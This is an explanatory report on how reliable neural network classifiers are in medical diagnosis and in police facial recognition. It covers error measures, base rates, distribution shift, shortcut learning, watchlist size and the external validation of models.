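# Neural networks in medical diagnosis and crowd surveillance: how reliable they are and who answers for their errors

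## How these classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by running the program on examples and correcting it, whereas older software followed rules written by people. Hospitals now use neural networks to look for disease in X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Police forces use them to compare the faces of passers-by with pictures of wanted people, and stadium and station operators can use them to estimate crowd density. Most of these systems are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a scan or a face image, to a category, usually by computing a score. Doctors and police officers act on this score, which is sometimes wrong. Interpreting a classifier's error rate requires knowing how the system produces the score and what total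 the errors are divided by.

### From labelled images to a score

The network receives a greyscale scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and processes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (commonly one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results on. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, call networks "deep" if they have several such layers between input and output. In networks for images, the early layers typically slide small filters across the picture to detect edges and textures, which later layers combine into larger patterns. The last layer produces a single number, z, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a score between 0 and 1.

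Before training, the weights are random and the score is useless. Training requires labelled images. For example, a mammogram (a breast X-ray) might be labelled y = 1 if a biopsy found cancer and y = 0 if the woman stayed healthy. A formula called the loss measures how far each score p is from its label y. A common choice is L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. If the woman has cancer, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. It moves every weight a small step that way and repeats with the next batch of images, often going through the whole collection dozens of times.

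The training procedure does not specify what the network should look for, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease. If the radiologists who labelled the training scans overlooked a type of tumour, training pushes the network towards missing it too. People call these models opaque because an engineer can print out every weight after training but cannot read from them reasons that a person could follow.

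Developers then test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training. Sparrow and Hatherley distinguish success on a properly labelled dataset from success at diagnosis in a clinic, and judged in 2019 that researchers had clinically validated few of the promising results. One reason results on a dataset and in a clinic can differ is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it processes in use.

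The system raises an alert or calls a case positive when the score is above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the system sends a scan that scores 0.35 to a radiologist as suspicious, but if the threshold is 0.4, it does not. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms, and no choice of threshold avoids this trade-off for the same network. The Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) leaves the balance to the police forces that use the software.

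Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the match threshold for the national police face search was raised in November 2024, after the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), an independent testing laboratory, had found that the search returned more false matches for some demographic groups. The higher threshold reduced both false and successful matches. Later that month, after complaints from operational police, the National Police Chiefs' Council lowered it again.

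### Faces and crowds

Face matching needs an extra step, because no developer could train a separate category for every person the police may look for. Developers train the network to turn a picture of a face into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. According to POST, the British Parliament's science office, the software finds a face in the image, turns its features into a template, and computes a similarity score between that template and those in a database. A common score is the cosine of the angle between two templates a and b, s = (a·b)/(|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point the same way.

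According to POST, some police systems ignore every similarity score below 0.6. A score of 0.6 is a position on one vendor's scale, not a 60% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. The same score from another vendor's software can correspond to a quite different error rate.

Crowd analysis software estimates crowd density or detects objects, falls or movements in video without identifying anyone. To train a density estimator, people mark every head in thousands of crowd pictures with a dot. The developers blur each dot into a small smudge whose values add up to 1, and train the network to reproduce the resulting density map from the picture alone. Summing the map over any part of the image gives an estimated number of people there, and dividing by the ground area gives people per square metre. The estimate can be more or less accurate, but it produces a false alarm or a missed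 warning only when an operator compares it with an alert threshold, such as five people per square metre.

Software for detecting weapons or falls usually draws a box around the suspected object or person and gives the box a score. Since video runs all day and has no natural unit like a patient, people who test these systems often count false alarms per camera per day.

### What hospitals and police use them for

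In medicine, the same network can serve in roles that leave very different amounts of work to a doctor. As a second reader, it gives an opinion on a scan that a radiologist also reads. In triage, it reorders the queue so that a head scan with a suspected bleed comes up first. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss usually causes a delay. In autonomous diagnosis, the result goes out without a specialist reading the image. LumineticsCore, which checks retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, works this way. Many products do less than any of these. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that the most common application was quantitative image analysis, in which software measures something in an image.

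The FDA's list has grown a good deal since that review, reaching 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest field, for 154. The FDA authorised 6 such devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025. Mesko also reports that 1,553 of the devices came through the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but doesn't have to run new clinical trials. Only 21 went through pre-market approval, the strictest route.

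The total counts products that companies may sell in the United States. It does not measure how many hospitals have bought one or how many scans they run through it. It is also incomplete because the FDA identifies devices by AI-related terms in their public summaries, a limitation the agency itself warns about, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the list.

British police use face matching in three ways. Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) compares a stored image of an unknown person, such as one from a doorbell camera, with a database after the event. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and a trained operator decides whether any is a match. Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of face images police have chosen for that operation, and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. In operator-initiated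 recognition, an officer photographs someone and checks the picture with a phone app. South Wales and Gwent police already use such an app. LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones* reports that about 100 Metropolitan Police officers began trying one in November 2026, which compares photos with around a million custody images.

Every police force in England and Wales uses RFR. Together with the National Crime Agency, they make more than 300,000 search requests a year. Biometric Update reports that two forces made over 25,000 requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand.

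In March 2026, POST counted 13 of the 43 forces as using LFR. Statewatch's *England* (2026), published in June, names 14 that are known to have used it, at least four of them for the first time in the preceding six months. The true number may be higher, since Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* mentions LFR arrest records from Northumbria, a force missing from Statewatch's list. Jacques's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (2025) summarises a consultancy's analysis that found 613 deployments between 2015 and September 2025, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025. The cameras had scanned 13.3 million faces by then, though anyone who walked past twice was counted twice. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more camera vans, in addition to the ten it had already funded.

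It is much harder to find out how widely crowd analysis is used. The British government has promised a public register of the AI tools that police forces use, but Statewatch found in June 2026 that no further details had emerged. Even a complete police register would leave out stadiums, shops and railway operators.

### The measures

Each output of a classifier, compared with the truth, is a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), true negative (TN) or false negative (FN). The usual measures are different ratios of these counts.

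| Measure | Calculation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of true cases flagged |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of non-cases left unflagged |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alerts that are correct |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Listed people correctly matched / listed people who pass | How often a listed person is matched |
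| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Unlisted people who trigger a match / unlisted people who pass | How often an unlisted person triggers a match |

TPIR is the watchlist equivalent of sensitivity, and FPIR corresponds to one minus specificity. FPIR, however, depends on the length of the watchlist. If comparing two strangers gives a false match with probability q, and the list holds N faces, an unlisted passer-by triggers an alert with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. This formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. When q is tiny, the probability is close to Nq, so doubling the watchlist nearly doubles the false alerts. An FPIR quoted without the list's size is therefore incomplete.

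All five measures apply to a single threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like the AUC because it lets them compare models before choosing a threshold, but a hospital has to run its software at one threshold, and two models with the same AUC can have different error rates at that threshold.

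A classifier is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 20% of the patients given a score of 0.2 turn out to have the disease. AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. If every score from a well-calibrated classifier were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who read the scores as risks would underestimate each risk by half.

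### Why rare targets make most alerts false

Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 54 of the 60 cancers and misses 6. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy people, which is 497. Of the 551 alerts, 54 are correct, so the PPV is about 10%. A flagged person probably does not have cancer, even though the sensitivity and specificity are both 90% or better. This is because the base rate, the share of true cases among everyone examined, is low. Healthy people outnumber the sick by about 166 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

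A higher threshold would raise the PPV but miss more cancers. If it raised specificity to 97.5% and cut sensitivity to 80%, false alerts would fall to about 249 and the PPV would rise to 16%, but the programme would miss 12 cancers instead of 6.

The same arithmetic applies to street surveillance, with more extreme numbers. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system has a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 0.02%. It produces 18 true alerts and 20 false ones, a PPV of about 47%. More than half the alerts are wrong, even though the false positive rate is 250 times lower than in the cancer example. If only 2 listed people pass, the expected number of true alerts drops to 1.8 while the number of false ones stays at 20, so the PPV falls to about 8%. The PPV therefore depends on how many listed people actually pass the camera. Listing someone who is in another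 city only adds another chance of a false match.

These assumptions are close to the results of the NPL's 2023 test of the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. *Police use of facial recognition* reports an 89% chance of identifying someone on the list and, when the list holds 10,000 images, at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of flagging someone who is not on it.

The Metropolitan Police's own figures are far better than those in the example. In 2024–25, POST reports, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were true, a PPV of 99.5%, with false alerts for 0.0003% of faces scanned. At that false-alert rate, the crowd of 100,000 with 20 listed people would produce 0.3 false alerts and a PPV of 98%; with 2 listed people, the PPV would still be about 86%. A higher base rate also raised the police's PPV. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security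 and liberty* (2026) reports that more than 3 million faces were scanned, which works out at nearly 70 true alerts per 100,000 faces, more than three times the number possible in the example. However, officers decided which alerts were false, and a count of alerts does not include listed people the system missed, so TPIR has to be measured in a test.

The researcher Daragh Murray evaluated six early trials by the same force and found that 8 of 42 matches were correct, which the New Statesman reports as an error rate of 81%. That figure is a share of alerts, whereas the 0.0003% is a share of faces. As a share of alerts, errors fell from 81% to 0.5%. This is a great improvement, but comparing 81% with 0.0003% would exaggerate it more than a thousandfold.

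The choice of denominator can also make a rule look stricter than it is. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* cites a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. In the crowd of 100,000, that would allow almost 100 false alerts alongside the 18 true ones, so a force could comply even if about 85% of its alerts were wrong. (The NPL found the Essex system substantially below the limit.) The document also records a scientific adviser's opinion that lowering the Essex threshold from 55 to 51 would bring a 1.7% gain in identifications and increase "the proportion of false alarms" by 0.23%, a trade he thought not necessarily worth making. It does not say what the 0.23% is a proportion of. The increase would hardly matter as a share of alerts, but as a share of faces scanned it would mean 230 extra false alerts per 100,000 people, more than twice the national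 limit.

### When an error is critical

A function is critical when an error does serious harm, is hard to reverse, and falls on someone who did not choose the system. Face unlock on a phone is not critical, because an owner it fails to recognise loses a few seconds and enters a passcode. A missed cancer meets all three conditions. The tumour may grow until the next screening round, and the patient, who may well have chosen to be screened, had no say in the software or its threshold. A false match on the street falls on someone who chose only to walk there. It can end within a minute if the officer looks properly at the two pictures, but it can also have serious consequences. Emily Keaney of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, lists wrongful intervention, accusation and arrest among the possible results in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve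 Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

The FDA has been considering a similar scale for medical devices built on generative AI, which, unlike the classifiers here, produce text or other open-ended output. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper would grade these devices by the harm a wrong output could do and by how far the device acts on its own. Autonomy matters because a person who properly checks the output has a chance to stop an error before it becomes hard to reverse.

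## Why a good test score may not hold in a new place

A developer who reports a sensitivity of 90% has measured it on one collection of images. Whether the figure holds in another hospital or on another street depends on how the places differ. Statisticians describe each place by a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability that an input x (a scan, or a face on camera) occurs with a true answer y (cancer or no cancer, on a watchlist or not). A test score is an average over the distribution the test images came from, so it predicts performance only on data from that distribution.

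### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given input is a true case. P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) describes what true cases and non-cases look like. *Shift Happens* (2021) counts any change in P(x, y) as a shift and classifies the main kinds according to which factor changes and which stays fixed.

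| Kind | Changes | Stays fixed | In medicine | In surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A new scanner makes darker images | Evening light replaces daylight |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | The disease is rarer among the patients | Fewer listed people walk past |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | Doctors redefine the disease | Watchlist photographs age |

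*Shift Happens* points out that a classifier can get worse under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, unless it has learned the best possible rule for every input. For example, a network that saw few dark images in training may do worse where they are common, because the training program had few chances to correct its errors on them.

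*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a network trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, to detect it in chest X-rays. In January the network flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more people have it. The probability of pneumonia given the same evidence, P(y | x), therefore rises too, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic. A model that still assumes August's base rate will underestimate the risk in ambiguous cases.

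*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) defines concept shift as a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome while the inputs look the same as before. If pathologists decide that a certain small lesion no longer counts as cancer, the correct answer for the same scan changes. The surveillance example fits if x is the similarity score. People on the list tend to score lower when their custody photograph is twelve years old, so a middling score that once almost always came from a stranger may now come from someone on the list. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports American government tests in which 45 of 105 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when searching 1.6 million police photographs. Only three stayed above 99% with 3 million photographs and a gap of at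 least 12 years between pictures. The number of photographs and the age gap changed at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to ageing.

Real changes usually span several rows of the table. A new hospital may have different scanners and sicker patients, and its staff may order different tests. Jeanselme and colleagues studied differences in test ordering by training models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and testing them on patients admitted on weekends. Models that ignored which tests staff ordered and when transferred less well.

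### Correcting for a new base rate

Label shift has an exact correction. Let π be the old prevalence and π′ the new one. Bayes' theorem, written as odds, gives

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Under label shift the first bracket is the same in both places. Dividing the equation for the new place by the equation for the old one therefore removes it:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

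*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same rule in terms of probabilities. The rule multiplies the old probability of each class by the ratio of the class's new base rate to its old base rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a well-calibrated network gives a scan a score of 0.9, and half the patients in its training data had the disease. The score means odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the new odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The probability of disease is then 1/12, or about 8%. This mismatch is realistic because developers commonly train image classifiers on balanced classes, which Lipton and colleagues note are rare in real tasks.

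Under pure label shift, the prevalence of a disease changes but the distribution of inputs within the sick and healthy groups does not. Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold stay the same, but calibration and positive predictive value (PPV) are affected. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct the calibration with a simple calculation, which does not change the ranking of patients.

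If the hospital does not know its prevalence, Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from the classifier's output. With two classes, the share of patients flagged, a, must equal sensitivity × π′ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π′), which rearranges to

π′ = (a − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The screening classifier from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, flagged 5.5% of women when 0.6% had cancer. If it began to flag 9.25%, the formula would give a new prevalence of 5% and a PPV of 49%, up from 10%. But this estimate assumes label shift. If prevalence had stayed at 0.6% and a new scanner had raised the false positive rate from 5% to 8.8%, the classifier would also flag 9.25%, but the PPV would have fallen to 6%. The hospital cannot distinguish between these two cases from the alert rate alone.

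### The limit on monitoring without labels

Hospitals have the scans immediately, but a confirmed diagnosis may take months, and police never learn the names of most people who pass a camera. Much monitoring therefore has to rely on the network's inputs and scores, without correct answers to check them against.

A monitoring program without labels cannot detect concept shift, a change in P(y | x), if P(x) stays the same. The program uses only x, so its chance of raising an alarm is the same before and after the change. If it gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of the months after the change. Collecting more unlabelled data does not help. In the screening example, suppose a new definition of cancer excludes 18 of the 54 cancers that the classifier flagged. The PPV drops from 10% to 6.5%, although the images and scores have not changed.

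Methods that detect failures without labels assume that the rule linking inputs to true answers is the same in training and in use. The mathematical guarantees for the monitor in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) depend on this assumption. The paper's hospital data also show that a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), does not always reduce accuracy. A model that predicted deaths within 14 days, trained on records from before 2018, lost little or no accuracy in later years. It did clearly worse when the researchers trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data.

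Misses are similarly hard to measure in face matching. Suppose the number of true alerts at a camera falls from 18 to 9. Only 10 listed people may have walked past instead of 20, or 20 may have walked past as before while ageing photographs halved the TPIR. Officers can't tell which happened, because they can check the faces that triggered alerts but nobody checks the other 100,000.

### Rules that tie on the test set

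A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the thing being detected. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a feature. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the positions.

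At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues stress that no test on data from the same source can tell such rules apart. A larger collection from that source would carry the same coincidence. An ordinary test does catch overfitting, in which a network handles its training images but fails on new ones of the same kind. Catching a shortcut requires images that differ systematically from the training images, such as stars and moons of random size, which would defeat a rule based on counting pixels. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so it could not have used position as a shortcut.

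In the table's terms, the network was given pictures from a new P(x). The answer for each picture under the intended rule stayed the same, but position no longer predicted the label.

A related problem is that a training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a procedure underspecified. In the same way, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, and nothing in the equations favours one of them.

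When a shortcut improves the test score, as with the surgical ink that doctors have drawn around suspicious moles, well-trained models will tend to use it, so two models from the same procedure should fail in the same way. Underspecification is a different problem, because two models from the same procedure can fail differently, depending on the random numbers that set their starting weights.

D'Amour and colleagues trained networks repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. Fifty networks that classify everyday photographs had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on the normal photographs was a poor guide to its rank on the pixelated ones. The researchers then trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease.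 The AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not explain the difference. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment on skin photographs gave weaker results, which the researchers call exploratory.

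A hospital that validates one trained copy of a model has evidence about that copy. If the supplier retrains the model and reports the same test score, the new version could still behave differently on images from the hospital's own camera.

### How false alerts grow with the watchlist

Police can invalidate a test result without changing the software, the camera or the crowd, simply by using a longer watchlist. The formula in the previous section shows by how much. If f is the probability that a passer-by falsely matches one particular listed face, the chance of no match in N independent comparisons is 1 − f multiplied by itself N times, which leaves

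FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is the chance that an unlisted person falsely matches a given face on a list of N faces, doubling the list multiplies that person's chance of setting off a false alert by 1 + (1 − f)^N, which is just under 2 as long as Nf is far below 1. The NPL's worst-case figure for the British police algorithm, 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000, implies an f of about 1 in 60 million. In a crowd of 100,000 unlisted people, a list of 10,000 would produce about 17 false alerts, a list of 20,000 about 33, and a list of 100,000 about 167. At this f, false alerts would grow noticeably more slowly than the list only if the list had many millions of faces.

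The comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same passer-by, and someone with a common sort of face may resemble several people on the list. False matches then fall on fewer people, so the formula overstates how many passers-by trigger an alert. Nf remains an upper limit however the comparisons are related, provided that f is the average for that crowd and that list.

Dependence also makes f harder to measure. A test with 1,000 people gives 499,500 pairs of strangers, but *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) shows that, where the correlations dominate, those pairs may carry only about as much information as 500 independent comparisons. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same FPIR formula but warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work by separate one-to-one comparisons. Only a trial with a full list will give the rate for those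 algorithms.

There is some support for treating f as fixed while the list grows. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found no systematic change in error rates per comparison, either in simulated data or between sets of 1,000 and 10,000 faces. However, the highest similarity score among the wrong faces does rise. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of the top-ranked match fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the database's size as it grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people. This matters most for retrospective searches, which return the most similar faces even if the right person isn't in the database, because the wrong face at the top is likely to be more convincing when the database is larger.

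### Groups with different base rates

The formula also assumes that f is the same for every pair of people. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) points out that false matches are more likely between people of the same demographic group, so members of a group that is heavily represented on the list face more false alerts. Suppose f is 3 in 100 million within either of two groups, A and B, and a tenth of that between them. If a list holds 8,000 people from A and 2,000 from B, an unlisted member of A triggers a false alert about once in 4,100 passes and an unlisted member of B about once in 11,900. The difference arises only because the list holds more people from A.

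Another disparity would remain even if f were equal for everyone. In a group of n people with base rate p, a classifier that misses a share FNR of true cases gives np(1 − FNR) true alerts. If its false positive rate is FPR, it gives n(1 − p)FPR false ones. The ratio of false to true alerts is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Equating the two and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied to groups:

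FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that never gives a false alert. For example, if 1% of patients in one group and 0.5% in another have a disease, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups has a PPV of 15% in the first and 8% in the second. Adjusting the thresholds to equalise the PPV would make the error rates unequal.

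The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, was nearly twice as likely to rate black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk as it was white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones. If high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups and the program missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The mathematics does not determine which measure to equalise, and Chouldechova, who wrote about COMPAS, describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

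### What has to be measured

The size of these effects in practice has to be measured, because the equations need values for f, for prevalence and for the similarity between old and new images, which algebra cannot supply. Even the direction of a change can be hard to predict. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on another, keeping the share of pneumonia cases and the mix of ages the same. Between the two makes, performance fell substantially in one direction and improved in the other. In a second experiment, networks that graded breast density on mammograms did worse on three unfamiliar scanners, by a different amount on each. Tests on familiar images with artificially altered brightness, contrast and sharpness had suggested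 that the networks would lose very little performance.

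## Tests on stored images

Most accuracy figures for medical and face-matching software come from tests on stored images. The testers collect a fixed set of pictures, establish the right answer for each, run the software on all of them and count the errors. In medicine they often ask doctors to read the same pictures. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Testers can run two programs on the same 10,000 scans and include more rare cancers than a clinic would see in years.

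The test set can contain mistakes. NIST (2021) removed some unsuitable images from the police photographs it uses to test face search, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces printed on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell, although the algorithms had not changed. In medicine, the equivalent is a scan with the wrong label. If a panel of radiologists sets the labels and the software finds a tumour that all of them overlooked, the testers will count the finding as a false positive.

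### Comparing software with doctors

How well doctors score can depend on the choice of cases. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) reports that 26 radiologists took ten mock versions of part of their qualifying exam, using 300 X-rays. All had recently passed the real exam, but on average they passed only four of the ten mocks, because the cases were harder. A program that failed most of those mocks could therefore still be as good as a qualified radiologist.

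The X-rays in that comparison were also new to the AI. An earlier comparison had 20 readers and 4,568 chest X-rays, but it tested the software on images from the same source as its training data, so it could not show how the software would do elsewhere. An early review covering all diseases found deep learning as sensitive and specific as health professionals, according to the trade publication Health Imaging. The reviewers based this finding on studies that reported their results clearly and tested the software on patients from outside the population used to develop it. Fewer than half of the studies they reviewed included such patients.

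### Results from other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms from studies published between 2015 and April 2021. Seventy of the 86 did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 of them lost at least 0.05 and 21 lost at least 0.10, enough to lower an AUC from 0.92 to 0.82. No characteristic of the studies was associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital had little help in predicting which products would work well on its own images.

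Another 2022 review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, but individual results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Only 31% of all the studies in the review used external validation, and over a third of those relied on public data. The average drop might be larger if every developer had tested on external data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed studies from January 2022 to June 2025, still describes doubts about performance in other hospitals as a major barrier to clinical use.

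A modest fall in AUC can accompany a large change in error rates at the threshold a hospital uses. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model using a deep convolutional neural* (2021) tested a network that looks for lesions in images from a swallowed camera. Its AUC fell from 0.998 in the internal test to 0.922 in the external test. At the same threshold of 0.5, specificity fell from 98.7% to 76.0%. In a recording of 50,000 normal images, the network would therefore flag about 12,000 instead of about 650.

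Even the external accuracy of 85% overstates how well this network would perform where lesions are less common. The published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are consistent only if about 69% of the external images showed lesions. If only 5% had shown them, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of about 77%.

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States take the 510(k) route to market, which does not require new clinical trials. A test on stored images may therefore be the best evidence a hospital can find before buying one. To judge the test, the hospital would need to know which hospitals and scanners supplied the images, how common the disease was in the images, and at what threshold the developer measured the errors.

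### Separating the patients from the model

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the model may be poor, or the patients may differ from those it was built for. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell these explanations apart. They train an autoencoder on patient records from the hospitals where the model was developed. This network compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs a record less accurately when the patient is unlike those it was trained on, so the reconstruction error measures how much a new patient differs from the development population.

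The next step depends on where doctors will use the model. If they will use it only in the hospitals that developed it, the researchers weight the outside patients so that their mix matches the development population, and check whether the model does as well as it did internally. If it still does worse, it may have overfitted, or the relation between patients' characteristics and the outcome may differ between the two groups. If the new hospital wants to use the model, its unusual patients matter as much as the others. The researchers then report results without weighting, separately for patients who resemble the development population and patients who do not.

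They tried this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals, predicting who would die within 30 days of receiving a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each hospital. In four of the five cases, the model did worse in ordinary external validation than in internal validation. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared in three of those four. At one of the three, errors rose gradually as patients became less similar to those in the training data, then jumped for the least similar tenth. Ordinary validation would have counted against that model, but the researchers conclude that the hospitals that supplied its training data could use it, provided that software withholds predictions for highly unusual patients.

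The model's results were clearly worse at every hospital for patients unlike the development population. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the researchers measured error mainly with the Brier score, which depends on the death rate as well as on the quality of the model. The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. If every patient in a group had a 3% risk and the model predicted exactly 3%, the expected score would be 0.029. In a group with a 6% risk and equally good predictions, it would be 0.056, which looks almost twice as bad. The data were also values such as age and kidney function rather than images. To use the method on scans, researchers would need a measure of similarity that picks up differences relevant to the diagnosis, and it is not obvious that reconstruction error would.

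### Chatbots that accept pictures

Researchers usually test general multimodal models, such as chatbots that accept images, in a different way. They give the model a scan and a question, then measure the share of its written answers that match the key. A written answer has no numerical score to compare with a threshold, so the test gives at most one combination of sensitivity and specificity. If the question lists five possible diagnoses, the model also needs to do much less to come up with the right one.

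A model may be able to answer a question without using the image. A question about a 70-year-old smoker who coughs blood suggests lung cancer before anyone opens the scan. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions with the images removed. If a model scored 60% with the images and 55% without them, the images would have contributed little. A model may also have been trained on published teaching cases and their answers, since developers use large amounts of text and images from the internet, so unpublished hospital scans make a better test.

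### Searching for people who are in the database, and people who aren't

Face search needs two kinds of test. The TPIR comes from mated searches, in which the person in the probe (the picture the tester submits) also has a photograph in the database that the software should find. The FPIR comes from non-mated searches, in which the person has no photograph there, so any match is false.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) distinguishes two ways of evaluating one-to-many searches. For police investigations, where a person reviews the most similar faces, NIST counts how often the right face comes first, whatever its similarity score. For uses such as aircraft boarding, where a person seldom checks the match, that score must also pass a threshold.

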